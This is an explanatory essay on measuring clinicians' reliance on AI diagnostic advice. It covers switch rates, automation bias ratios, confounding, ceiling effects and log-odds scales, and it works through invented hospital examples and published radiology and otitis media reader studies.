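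In the practice diagram, an arrow runs from seniority to accuracy and another from accuracy to deference, so accuracy is a mediator. Radiologists improve by reading thousands of images, and they defer less because they read better.

Both processes can operate in the same hospital, and other common causes may offset them. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that their results may reflect a cohort effect, since doctors who trained decades ago had less exposure to evidence-based medicine, and that today's young doctors may not decline in the same way. The year a doctor trained determines both how long she has practised and what she was taught. If teaching has improved, comparing juniors with seniors will understate how much practice improves accuracy.

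It is hard to tell selection from practice. Suppose a hospital has 100 junior and 100 senior radiologists. After wrong advice, strong readers abandon 5% of their correct answers and weak readers abandon 35%, whatever their seniority.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong readers | 20 | 80 |
| Weak readers | 80 | 20 |
| Switch rate among strong readers | 5% | 5% |
| Switch rate among weak readers | 35% | 35% |
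| Average switch rate | 29% | 11% |

Practice could have produced these numbers. The 100 seniors may have begun like today's juniors, with 20 strong readers and 80 weak ones, and 60 of the weak ones may have become strong over the years. Selection could also have produced them. Perhaps 400 juniors started 20 years ago, 80 of them strong and 320 weak. If nobody improved, all the strong readers stayed, and 300 of the weak ones left for other work, the hospital would still have 80 strong seniors and 20 weak ones.

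The total effect of experience is how much years of practice change a doctor's switch rate by every route, including better reading. It is a fall of 18 percentage points if practice produced the differences in the table, and zero if selection did, because in that case no doctor's switch rate changed.

The remaining effect, which statisticians usually call the direct effect, is the difference that experience would make if the doctor's accuracy stayed the same. It is zero in both versions of the story, because strong juniors switch exactly as often as strong seniors, and weak juniors as often as weak seniors. In simple cases like this one,

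total effect = (change in accuracy due to experience × effect of accuracy on switching) + remaining effect.

If practice produced the pattern in the table, experience raised the share of strong readers by 60 percentage points, and being a strong reader lowers the switch rate by 30 points. The total effect of experience on the switch rate is therefore 0.6 × (−30) + 0 = −18 points, where the 0 is the direct effect of experience.

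A gap that disappears when researchers hold accuracy constant shows neither that experience is useless nor that it works through accuracy. *Assessing Physicians’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices in Occupational Disease Diagnosis*, a survey unrelated to AI, illustrates how easily people can read too much into such a result. Doctors with longer experience had better practice scores, but the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. They concluded that experience probably worked through training and the workplace. Selection could have produced the same result, for instance if well-run clinics both train their doctors and keep them longer. The association also may not have disappeared. After adjustment, the odds of a good score were still an estimated 54% higher for the more experienced doctors, with a confidence interval from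 32% lower to about three and a half times as high.

The mammography data from Gandomkar and colleagues can't distinguish learning from the departure of weak readers. Scores rose over the first ten years or so and varied a little less among experienced readers than among beginners, but either process would produce that pattern. Choudhry and colleagues say the best study would follow the same doctors over time, though they consider this impractical.

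### Who needs which effect?

A hospital deciding whom to supervise next month needs to know which doctors will abandon correct diagnoses, and it doesn't need to estimate either effect to find out. In the invented hospital, juniors abandon them far more often. Holding accuracy constant here would be a mistake, because the patient suffers the same harm whether the doctor was too trusting or just not very good at reading X-rays.

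The total effect matters when the hospital plans further ahead. If practice produced the gap, the problem will mostly fade as today's juniors gain experience, and the hospital can speed this up by giving them more images to read. If selection produced it, more practice won't help, and the hospital should look at how it recruits.

A psychologist studying whether experience changes deference needs the effect of experience that remains after adjusting for unaided accuracy. She wants to know whether doctors learn something about advice itself over 20 years of practice, such as when to doubt a confident colleague or machine, in addition to what they learn about fractures. In the invented hospital, seniors have learned nothing extra about advice, even though they switch less than half as often as juniors.

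The remaining effect of experience may also vary with skill. Experience might make strong readers more willing to overrule the AI but have no influence on weak readers, whose own readings give them little basis for overruling it. A single average would then describe neither group, so researchers should state the level of unaided accuracy at which they are comparing readers.

### Should hospitals use titles?

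There are good practical reasons to use titles. A hospital already knows every doctor's title before it installs an AI tool, and even a new locum has a title but no test score. Each participant in the study by Gandomkar and colleagues had to read 60 mammograms to get one score, and that score is a poor guide to how well the same person reads chest X-rays or brain scans. Titles also avoid the noise that luck in a short test adds to any baseline score.

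But a rule based on titles misclassifies many people. If the invented hospital requires a second signature from every junior, it will check 20 strong juniors who don't need it and miss 20 weak seniors who do. Missing the seniors is the more serious problem, since colleagues may be slow to question them. The rule would probably work less well in real hospitals, because seniority accounts for more than a third of the variation in skill in the invented hospital, whereas years of experience accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores among the mammogram readers.

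Hospitals could predict readers' accuracy better, without testing anyone, by asking a few more questions. Gandomkar and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted readers' scores from the difficulty of the test and a questionnaire covering years of experience, caseload and specialist training. Given one reader from the better half and one from the worse half, the model would pick the better reader about 78% of the time. A simpler model using only caseload and test difficulty would do so 68% of the time.

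Even an accurate forecast of how well a doctor reads without AI is not enough to predict how that doctor will respond to it. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the tool directly, on cases like the hospital's own. This is the better policy for hospitals that can afford it. Extra supervision for juniors is a reasonable start for the others, provided that nobody treats seniority as proof that a doctor will resist bad advice.

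### When holding accuracy constant misleads

To find the remaining effect, the psychologist might compare juniors and seniors with the same unaided accuracy. This works in the invented hospital, where only accuracy influences switching, but it can fail badly if something she hasn't measured affects both accuracy and deference.

Motivation could plausibly affect both unaided accuracy and reliance on AI. Motivated doctors study more, which makes them more accurate, and they may also check the AI's suggestions more carefully. Suppose that half of all juniors and half of all seniors are motivated. An unmotivated junior gets 60% of cases right without AI. Seniority adds 10 percentage points, and motivation adds another 10. After wrong advice, motivated doctors abandon 10% of their correct answers and unmotivated doctors abandon 30%, regardless of seniority or accuracy.

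| | Unaided accuracy | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated juniors | 60% | 30% |
| Motivated juniors | 70% | 10% |
| Unmotivated seniors | 70% | 30% |
| Motivated seniors | 80% | 10% |

Experience has no effect on switching here, and a plain comparison shows this, because juniors and seniors both average 20%. But the psychologist compares only doctors who are right 70% of the time. The juniors at that level are all motivated and the seniors are all unmotivated, so she finds switch rates of 10% for juniors and 30% for seniors, and wrongly concludes that experience triples the rate at which doctors abandon correct answers.

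The mistake arises because people can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A second-year resident who reads as well as a consultant is unusual, and so is a consultant who reads no better than a resident. Whatever makes them unusual may also affect how they treat advice.

The error can also run in the other direction. Some doctors may study hard because they doubt themselves, and the same doubt may lead them to accept the AI's answer. Juniors who match their seniors' accuracy would then include many anxious people who defer readily, and experience would seem to protect against deference when it doesn't. Confidence may affect deference. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a review of chest imaging studies, discusses Gaube and colleagues' finding that radiologists were generally not averse to advice from AI. It suggests that the radiologists failed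 to improve with AI because they were confident in their own abilities, not because they distrusted the software.

Researchers can ask clinicians how confident they are and adjust for the answers, as in the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*. But confidence may be a mediator too. If years of practice make pathologists more confident, and confident pathologists rely less on AI, the adjustment removed part of experience's effect, and the total effect is larger than the published estimate. If instead confident people are more likely to stay in pathology, the adjustment correctly removed a confounder.

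## Does agreeing with wrong advice show reliance?

Researchers often count every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. Ten of the 22 experiments covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used this measure, which is based only on the advice and the final answer.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that counting all agreement with wrong advice as reliance mixes people who changed their answer because of the AI with people who had already reached the same answer. They consider the difference ethically important. An AI does harm if it leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, but only fails to help if it repeats a mistake she had already made.

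### Skill and deference in one score

Three quantities determine how many cases a reader gets right when the advice is wrong. Let *b* be her unaided accuracy on those cases, *s* her switch rate, and *r* the share of her initial errors that she corrects despite the wrong advice. Then

accuracy under wrong advice = *b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*r*.

The first term represents the correct answers she keeps, and the second represents the mistakes she corrects. On a yes-or-no question, *r* is usually small because a reader who starts with the wrong answer already agrees with the AI's wrong advice.

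Suppose two radiologists each abandon half of their correct answers after wrong advice and never correct a mistake, so *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0. Their unaided accuracies are 0.4 and 0.9. Out of 100 cases with wrong advice, the weaker reader starts with 40 correct answers and keeps 20, scoring 20%, while the stronger reader starts with 90 and keeps 45, scoring 45%. The 25-point gap comes entirely from the difference in unaided accuracy, since both give up correct answers at the same rate.

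Counting agreements with the AI's wrong advice is even more misleading, because the count includes cases the reader would have gotten wrong without the AI. If the cases are yes-or-no questions, the weaker reader agrees with the wrong advice 80 times, but she would have given the wrong answer in 60 of those cases anyway, so the AI changed her mind only 20 times. The stronger reader agrees with it only 55 times, but the AI changed her mind in 45 of those cases.

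These invented scores are close to the 19.8% and 45.5% scored by the least and most experienced groups in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They are only an illustration, because that experiment had no unaided readings and other values fit just as well. For example, if both groups would have graded 60% correctly without help, switch rates of 67% and 24% would produce almost the same two scores. The most experienced group would then have been more resistant to wrong advice but no more accurate without help.

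### Counting only answers that were right at first

The usual remedy is to ignore the cases each reader initially got wrong and calculate the reader's switch rate on the rest. This removes *b* from the formula, but it creates a new problem because readers of different skill are initially right about different cases.

Suppose a junior and a senior doctor each read the same 20 chest X-rays, 10 easy and 10 hard, and the AI is wrong about all of them. At first, both get every easy X-ray right, but the junior gets only 2 of the hard ones right and the senior gets 8. They are equally suggestible, because each abandons 10% of her correct answers on easy X-rays and 50% on hard ones. Neither corrects any mistakes.

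| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Easy X-rays right alone | 10 | 10 |
| Hard X-rays right alone | 2 | 8 |
| Correct easy answers abandoned | 1 | 1 |
| Correct hard answers abandoned | 1 | 4 |
| Switch rate | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 5 of 18 (27.8%) |
| Final answers that agree with the wrong advice | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The senior's higher switch rate makes her look more suggestible, although the two doctors respond identically to wrong advice about any given type of X-ray. Her rate includes eight hard X-rays, on which wrong advice easily changes either doctor's correct diagnosis. The junior's includes only two, because it excludes the eight she misread. If researchers count agreements with the AI instead, the junior looks more suggestible. Both rankings come from the difference in skill.

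Lucky guesses can bias the switch rate in the other direction. Suppose two other doctors read 100 X-rays with two possible diagnoses, and the AI is again wrong every time. Each doctor abandons 10% of the correct diagnoses she is sure of, and follows the AI whenever she is guessing. The junior knows 40 answers and guesses the other 60, getting 30 right. After wrong advice she gives up 4 of the answers she knew and all 30 lucky guesses, so her switch rate is 34 out of 70, or 49%. The senior knows 80 answers and guesses the other 20, getting 10 right. She gives up 8 + 10 = 18 out of 90, or 20%.

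The junior's switch rate is more than twice as high, but both doctors are following the same rule, which is sensible if the AI is usually right. A doctor who abandons a guess doesn't show automation bias in the strict sense, because her own reading gave her no good reason to disagree with the AI.

Hard cases and lucky guesses both affect the comparison in a real study, and it is hard to predict which will matter more. A lower switch rate among seniors could therefore understate or overstate how much less they defer to the AI.

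Researchers can reduce the first problem by comparing juniors and seniors on the same images. In the example with 20 X-rays, both doctors abandon 10% of correct easy answers and 50% of correct hard ones, so the apparent difference disappears. With real images, researchers can include the difficulty of each image in a statistical model. This doesn't remove the second problem, because a junior may guess correctly on an image that is obvious to a senior. Asking readers how confident they are before they see the advice helps identify such guesses, though some people are overconfident.

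### How unaided accuracy affects other measures

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for a number instead of a yes or no. They then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves as a share of the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, it is

|*F* − *I*| / |*A* − *I*|.

This equals the reliance score from the pathology experiment whenever the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice.

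Less accurate readers have good reason to give advice more weight. Suppose the typical error (standard deviation) is 10 percentage points for the AI's estimates, 10 for a senior's, and 20 for a junior's. If these errors are independent and nobody is consistently too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's estimate is the reader's squared error divided by the sum of the reader's and the AI's squared errors. That is 400/500 = 0.8 for the junior and 100/200 = 0.5 for the senior. A junior who gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.7 is therefore deferring too little, even though the same weight would be too high for the senior.

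The weight of advice is also unstable when a reader's first estimate is already close to the AI's. If the AI's estimate is 60% and a pathologist moves from 58% to 60%, she scores 1, the same as someone who abandoned a very different estimate to adopt the AI's. A colleague who makes the same two-point change from 30% to 32% scores 0.07. When the AI is right, accurate readers will often start close to it, so small changes will have a large effect on their scores.

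In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) note that the weight of advice does not show whether a change is for the better, and they consider the measure informative only for numerical answers. On a yes-or-no diagnosis, a reader who initially disagrees with the AI can score only 1 for switching or 0 for keeping her answer.

### Two proportions that belong together

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for whether the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that a person keeps after wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that a person corrects after right advice. Both require the person to answer before seeing the advice, and both exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

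Relative self-reliance is one minus the switch rate, so hard cases and lucky guesses distort it just as they distort the switch rate. Relative AI reliance has the reverse problem because it includes only cases that the reader first got wrong, and an excellent reader gets few wrong, mostly the hardest images. If the AI is right about 30 images, a reader who is 90% accurate unaided has about 3 mistakes to correct, while one who is 60% accurate has about 12. A single image can therefore change the excellent reader's score by a third.

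An online experiment by Schemmer and colleagues illustrates why researchers need both measures. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was real or fake, then saw the AI's verdict on it and could change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group of 100 people saw only the verdict, and another group also saw which words had influenced it.

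In the group that saw only the verdict, participants kept 71.9% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group also kept 70.4% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, so they switched about as often when the AI was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%). They seem to have been generally reluctant to change their minds and to have had little ability to tell good advice from bad. This is not surprising, since their unaided accuracy was 55.5%, barely better than chance.

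The group that saw the highlighted words did somewhat better, switching about 31% of the time when the AI was wrong and 39% when it was right. A researcher who looked only at relative self-reliance would have slightly preferred the first group.

### Ratios of technology dominance

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, introduced measures of "technology dominance", meaning the influence of a machine on people's decisions. They start from the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. Their automation bias ratio uses the two combinations in which a person is right at first and the AI is wrong. If *D* is the number of these correct answers that people drop, *K* the number they keep, and *N* the total number of decisions, including those with correct advice, the formula given by Campagner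 and colleagues is

automation bias ratio = [*D* / (*N* − *D*)] × [(*N* − *K*) / *K*].

When wrong advice is rare, *D* and *K* are both small compared with *N*, so the ratio is roughly *D*/*K*, or *s*/(1 − *s*), and depends only on the switch rate *s*. A switch rate of 20% gives a ratio of about 0.25, and a rate of 50% gives a ratio of 1.

Campagner and colleagues regard a ratio below or close to 1 as no significant indication of automation bias. This standard is lenient, since a clinician with a ratio of 1 gives up half of her correct diagnoses when the AI is wrong. A ratio of 1 also corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0.5 by their own formula, not 0 as they write.

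When wrong advice is common, unaided accuracy directly affects the ratio. Suppose two readers each judge 100 cases, the AI is wrong about all of them, and both readers have a switch rate of 30%. The reader with an unaided accuracy of 90% drops 27 correct answers and keeps 63, which gives a ratio of 0.22. The reader with an accuracy of 40% drops 12 and keeps 28, which gives 0.35. The weaker reader looks more biased, although both drop the same share of their correct answers.

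Campagner and colleagues prefer their ratio to relative self-reliance partly because it uses every decision, which they say gives it a larger effective sample. But the extra decisions don't help much. How someone behaves when the AI is right is not direct evidence of how they behave when it is wrong, so the ratio's precision still depends mainly on *D* and *K*.

They also use a second ratio, for "self-anchoring bias", which compares the wrong answers that people keep after correct advice with the wrong answers that they correct. In one of their experiments, 12 radiologists judged 120 MRI scans of knees, first alone and then with a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 79% of the time, and the AI 80%. Their automation bias ratio was only 0.02, but their self-anchoring ratio was 6.94. They almost never gave up a correct answer because they rarely changed any answer, switching to the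 AI's diagnosis in just 3% of all decisions.

### How much should a reader rely on the AI?

A clinician who makes the best use of an imperfect AI will sometimes follow wrong advice, because nobody can know for certain which advice is wrong. Each measure so far counts this as a failure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between her own answer and the AI's so as to be right as often as possible. A person over-relies on the AI if she sides with it in more disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would.

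How much a reader should rely on an AI depends heavily on the reader's unaided accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its errors are independent of the reader's. A reader who is right 60% of the time will disagree with it in 44 cases, and the AI will be right in 32 of them. A reader who is right 90% of the time will disagree with it in 26 cases, and the AI will be right in 8. If neither reader has any other clue to when the AI is right, the less accurate reader should follow it in every disagreement and the more accurate reader should never follow it.

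Taking this advice raises the weaker reader's accuracy from 60% to 80%. But her switch rate is 100%, so by that measure her automation bias is as high as possible. When a study finds that juniors switch more often, they may be acting reasonably because they know their limits.

Real readers do have other clues, such as how clear the image is. The framework therefore divides the accuracy people lose, compared with the ideal decision-maker, into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

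Suppose a reader and the AI disagree on 20 cases. In 12 of them, the image gives the reader reason to think that the AI has a 90% chance of being right, and in the other 8, only a 25% chance. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only in the first 12 and expects to get 16.8 of the 20 right. A reader who follows the AI in all 20 expects to get 12.8 right, and the shortfall of 4 is reliance loss. A reader who follows it in 12 cases picked at random has the ideal level of reliance but expects to get only about 10.6 right, and the shortfall of about 6.2 is all discrimination loss.

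The framework also gives a different explanation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. If the same is true of doctors, teaching juniors to be more sceptical in general would help less than teaching them to recognise the images that the AI tends to misread.

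Campagner and colleagues object that this approach ignores the rejection of wrong advice. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, but discrimination loss does include failures to reject wrong advice. Researchers must also estimate how the ideal decision-maker would have behaved, which is difficult in practice. If every image is different, a model can fit the data too closely and make the ideal look unrealistically good. The framework therefore calculates upper and lower bounds, but these may be far apart in a reader study with only a dozen wrong suggestions.

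### Ear infections and a fictitious AI

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a Swedish experiment on middle ear infections, shows how these measures work with real clinicians. Most of the 259 participants were doctors training to be general practitioners, and the rest were qualified general practitioners or medical students. They viewed 21 photographs of eardrums on a large screen, for 30 seconds each. Every photograph came with the same story, of an 18-month-old boy with a cold and three days of earache. Participants had to decide whether the eardrum was normal, had an acute infection, or had fluid behind it without an acute infection.

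Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis. These supposedly came from an AI, but one of the researchers had made them up. The probabilities favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for the other 3.

| Clinical experience | Participants | Right alone, all 21 images | Right alone, 3 images with wrong advice | Right with wrong advice | Automation bias ratio |
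|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 64% | 35% | 17% | 1.4 |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 61% | 40% | 24% | 1.2 |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 64% | 42% | 27% | 1.1 |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 69% | 56% | 36% | 0.9 |

The formula from the start of this section reproduces the overall result. On the three photographs with wrong advice, participants working alone gave 322 correct answers out of 777, so *b* was 0.41. They dropped 174 of those correct answers after seeing the advice, so *s* was 0.54. They also corrected 44 of their 455 initial mistakes despite the wrong advice, so *r* was 0.10. Accuracy with wrong advice should be 0.41 × 0.46 + 0.59 × 0.10, or about 25%, which matches the published figure.

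The automation bias ratio falls steadily with experience, from 1.4 for students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience, which seems to support the idea that experience protects clinicians. Since wrong advice was rare, the ratios are easy to convert into approximate switch rates. These are 58% for students and 47% for the most experienced doctors, a much smaller difference than it appears from the ratios.

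The groups also differed in how well they read these three photographs on their own. Students were right 35% of the time, about the same as picking one of the three diagnoses at random. Many of their correct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses, and a student who gives up a lucky guess is not overriding sound judgment. The most experienced doctors were right 56% of the time, so they probably had good reasons for more of their correct answers.

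Matching the groups on overall accuracy would not have solved this problem. Students and doctors with 6 to 10 years' experience both got 64% of the 21 photographs right, but the doctors scored 7 percentage points higher on the three that mattered.

With wrong advice, the most experienced doctors scored 19 points higher than students. If students had started with an unaided accuracy of 56% but otherwise responded to the advice as they did, the formula gives them a score of about 25% instead of 17%. The difference in unaided accuracy therefore accounts for about 8 of the 19 points. The rest reflects experienced doctors' lower switch rate and greater success in correcting mistakes, both of which may also depend on skill.

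The most experienced physicians' accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, from 56% to 36%, compared with 18 points for students. These are the paper's own figures, and they contradict its conclusion that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. A ratio of 0.9 means only that these physicians kept slightly more of their correct answers than they dropped.

Participants saw every photograph twice, so they may have changed some answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. Even when the AI agreed with a correct first answer, participants sometimes switched to a wrong one. The rate of these switches was 9% if calculated from the published counts, but about 2% if calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. Both are far below the 54% switch rate after wrong advice, so the advice probably caused most of the switching. The comparison is imperfect because the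 three photographs with wrong advice were harder than the others, and people change their answers more often on hard cases.

The most experienced doctors accepted more correct advice than students did, as well as rejecting more wrong advice, so they were not simply ignoring the AI. The study measured their response to correct advice with a second ratio, "detrimental algorithmic aversion", which compares the wrong answers that people kept after correct advice with those they corrected. It was 1.1 for students and 0.68 for the most experienced doctors. Together, the two ratios suggest that the experienced doctors were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Doctors who understand eardrums better would probably be better at this even if they had learned nothing about advice from experience.

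Participants lost more accuracy by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much. The fictitious AI was correct on 86% of the photographs, whereas participants were correct on 64% alone and 75% with its help. Even the most experienced group, at 80% with AI, would have done better by copying every suggestion. Participants could not have known this, because the researchers told them nothing about the AI's accuracy. But reporting only the students' automation bias ratio of 1.4 would give the impression that the students should have trusted the AI less.

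The trend in the ratios could also be due to chance. The students' switch rate comes from about 77 correct answers and the most experienced doctors' from about 57. If we treat those answers as independent, the 11-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 28 points. The true uncertainty is greater because all the answers concern the same three photographs, one of which shows a severely deformed eardrum.

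The researchers asked participants to rate their confidence in every diagnosis before they saw the advice, so they could compare students and experienced doctors who gave the same correct answer to the same photograph with the same confidence. If the students still switched answers more often, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to lucky guesses or harder cases.

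## How do ceilings and floors distort comparisons of juniors and seniors?

A reader who is right 95% of the time without AI can gain at most 5 percentage points from it, while a reader who is right 60% of the time can gain up to 40. This limit on the better reader's gain is a ceiling effect. When the advice is wrong, the better reader can lose more correct answers, because the weaker reader starts closer to the floor, the lowest possible score.

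Suppose a junior and a senior respond to AI in the same way. Each corrects half of her mistakes when the AI's advice is right and abandons a fifth of her correct answers when it is wrong.

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 60% | 95% |
| Right after correct advice | 80% | 97.5% |
| Gain (percentage points) | 20 | 2.5 |
| Right after wrong advice | 48% | 76% |
| Loss (percentage points) | 12 | 19 |

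Correct advice raises the junior's accuracy by eight times as many percentage points as the senior's, and wrong advice lowers the senior's by over 1.5 times as many as the junior's. A ceiling therefore makes it easier to find that juniors gain more from AI but harder to find that they lose more. If juniors start with fewer correct answers than seniors and still lose more points to wrong advice, the ceiling does not explain their larger loss.

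Reviews usually compare juniors' and seniors' gains in percentage points. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that less experienced readers generally had the greatest absolute gains and specialists had smaller ones. A ceiling effect alone could produce this pattern. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule*, a meta-analysis, reports that sensitivity rose by 17.4 percentage points for juniors and 11 for seniors. It warns against concluding that juniors benefit more, because only one study covered seniors and researchers defined "junior" inconsistently.

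Sometimes the more experienced reader has more room to improve. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer, compared two radiologists. The one with 26 years' experience improved significantly with AI, and the one with 15 years did not. The second had been more accurate without AI, and the paper suggests a ceiling effect. Two readers are too few to establish much, but comparing them only by years in practice would suggest that AI helps more experienced radiologists more.

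### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether two improvements are the same size can depend on the unit of measurement. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

Statisticians often measure accuracy in log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If *p* is the share of right answers,

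log-odds = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has log-odds of 2.20, and 99% has log-odds of 4.60. The log-odds scale has no upper limit, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy raises the log-odds more near 100% than near 50%.

Suppose AI raises a junior's accuracy from 60% to 75% and a senior's from 90% to 95%.

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without and with AI | 60% → 75% | 90% → 95% |
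| Gain in percentage points | 15 | 5 |
| Log-odds without and with AI | 0.41 → 1.10 | 2.20 → 2.94 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Share of mistakes eliminated | 37.5% | 50% |

The junior gains three times as much in points, but the senior gains slightly more in log-odds and eliminates a larger share of her mistakes. All three comparisons are correct, so a claim that AI helps juniors more is incomplete unless it names the scale.

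### Which interactions survive a change of scale?

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains the general problem with an imaginary memory experiment. People try to recall something after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall falls further in the second. Psychologists care about recall because it reflects the quality of the information in memory, but they rarely know how that quality translates into the probability of recall. The larger drop therefore doesn't by itself show that people forget faster in the second condition.

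Loftus drew four possible curves relating recall scores to memory quality. On two of them, quality falls further in the second condition, as recall does. On another it falls equally in both, and on the last it falls further in the first. The same recall scores therefore support three different conclusions about forgetting, depending on the curve.

Changing the scale cannot remove a crossing interaction, in which AI raises one group's accuracy and lowers the other's. Suppose AI raises juniors from 60% to 75% but lowers seniors from 90% to 85%. On any scale that ranks higher accuracy above lower accuracy, AI helps the juniors and harms the seniors. Crossing interactions are uncommon, at least in some fields. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classed only 4 of 66 significant interactions as impossible to remove by changing the scale.

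People who say that experience protects clinicians usually expect wrong advice to harm both groups, but juniors more. Some change of scale could remove this difference, because it isn't a crossing interaction. How plausible that scale is depends on where the groups start. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions lowered the least experienced group's accuracy more than the most experienced group's, both in points and in log-odds (2.77 against 1.72). To make the falls equal, a scale would have to treat the groups' gap of 2.6 points with right suggestions as equal to their gap of 25.7 points with wrong ones. Such a scale is hard to justify, so the finding is fairly safe from this objection.

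In the Swedish experiment on ear infections, which group lost more accuracy depends on the scale used. On the three photographs with wrong advice, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell slightly more than the students' in percentage points but slightly less in log-odds (0.82 against 0.97). Since the students had less accuracy to lose, neither comparison settles which group was more easily misled.

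### When are percentage points the right scale?

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, argue that the right scale depends on the decision. They simulated a company that offers mentoring to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring cut the quitting rate from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. It helped on-site workers more in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but remote workers more in log-odds. If the company wants to prevent as many resignations as possible this year, it should mentor the on-site workers.

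A hospital that counts harmed patients should use percentage points for the same reason. If the junior and senior in the log-odds example each read 1,000 cases a year, AI prevents 150 wrong diagnoses by the junior and 50 by the senior, even though the senior's improvement looks larger in log-odds. The hospital should also consider caseload. If the senior reads 5,000 cases a year, AI would prevent 250 wrong diagnoses, so it might be better to give the software licence to the senior.

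Researchers who want to know how readily each doctor responds to advice have less reason to prefer points, because the same response produces different gains and losses at different baselines. Log-odds can also mislead them. The two doctors in the first table were constructed to respond identically, yet wrong advice lowered the junior's log-odds by 0.49 and the senior's by 1.79. Counting how often each doctor switches after right and after wrong advice is a better measure, subject to the cautions about difficulty and guessing that apply to switch rates.

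Rohrer and Arslan note that psychologists tend to interpret logistic regression coefficients, which are in log-odds, while economists and sociologists generally prefer probabilities. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting results on every scale that researchers could reasonably defend.

### Recent reader studies on both scales

*From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few AI studies that give every reader's score. Three spine surgeons used X-rays of 50 adolescents with a curved spine to judge from the pelvis whether each patient still had substantial growth ahead, which affects decisions about braces and surgery. They read the X-rays first without AI and then, at least a week later, with an AI's answer and a heatmap. The paper reports that the junior surgeons improved most. The last column below converts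 its accuracy figures to log-odds.

| Surgeon's experience | Right alone | Right with AI | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 43 of 50 (86%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 2 | 0.18 |
| 5 years | 39 of 50 (78%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 10 | 0.73 |
| 3 years | 36 of 50 (72%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 14 | 0.87 |

The juniors gained five to seven times as much as the senior in percentage points and four to five times as much in log-odds, so the limit at 100% explains little of the difference. The senior had seven mistakes to correct and still had six at the end.

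However, the log-odds result depends on just a few X-rays. If the senior had classified three more correctly with AI, her log-odds gain would have been 0.94, larger than either junior's. Her gain in points would still have been the smallest, at 8.

The AI's own accuracy probably matters more here. The model was right on 87.5% of the full test set, from which the 50 X-rays came. Copying an AI of that accuracy would add 1.5, 9.5 and 15.5 points to the three baselines. The actual gains were 2, 10 and 14. The surgeons sometimes disagreed with the AI, so they weren't simply copying it, but the similar gains suggest that the senior gained little because the AI was barely more accurate than she was. Using log-odds cannot remove this limit. Testing whether seniors are less open to good advice requires an AI that is clearly more accurate than they are.

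In the Taiwanese study *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs Among Readers* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 18 people, from junior radiographers to board-certified radiologists, checked 125 chest X-rays for collapsed lungs without and with AI. The AI had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.908 for the radiologists and less for every other group. In the study's statistical model, AI raised accuracy by 0.76 for juniors and 0.33 for seniors, a significant difference (p = 0.03). These estimates are probably in log-odds, the usual scale for models of right and wrong answers. If so, juniors gained more even on a scale without a ceiling. But juniors were also much less accurate without AI, so the result doesn't show whether they gained more because they had less experience or because their baseline accuracy was lower.

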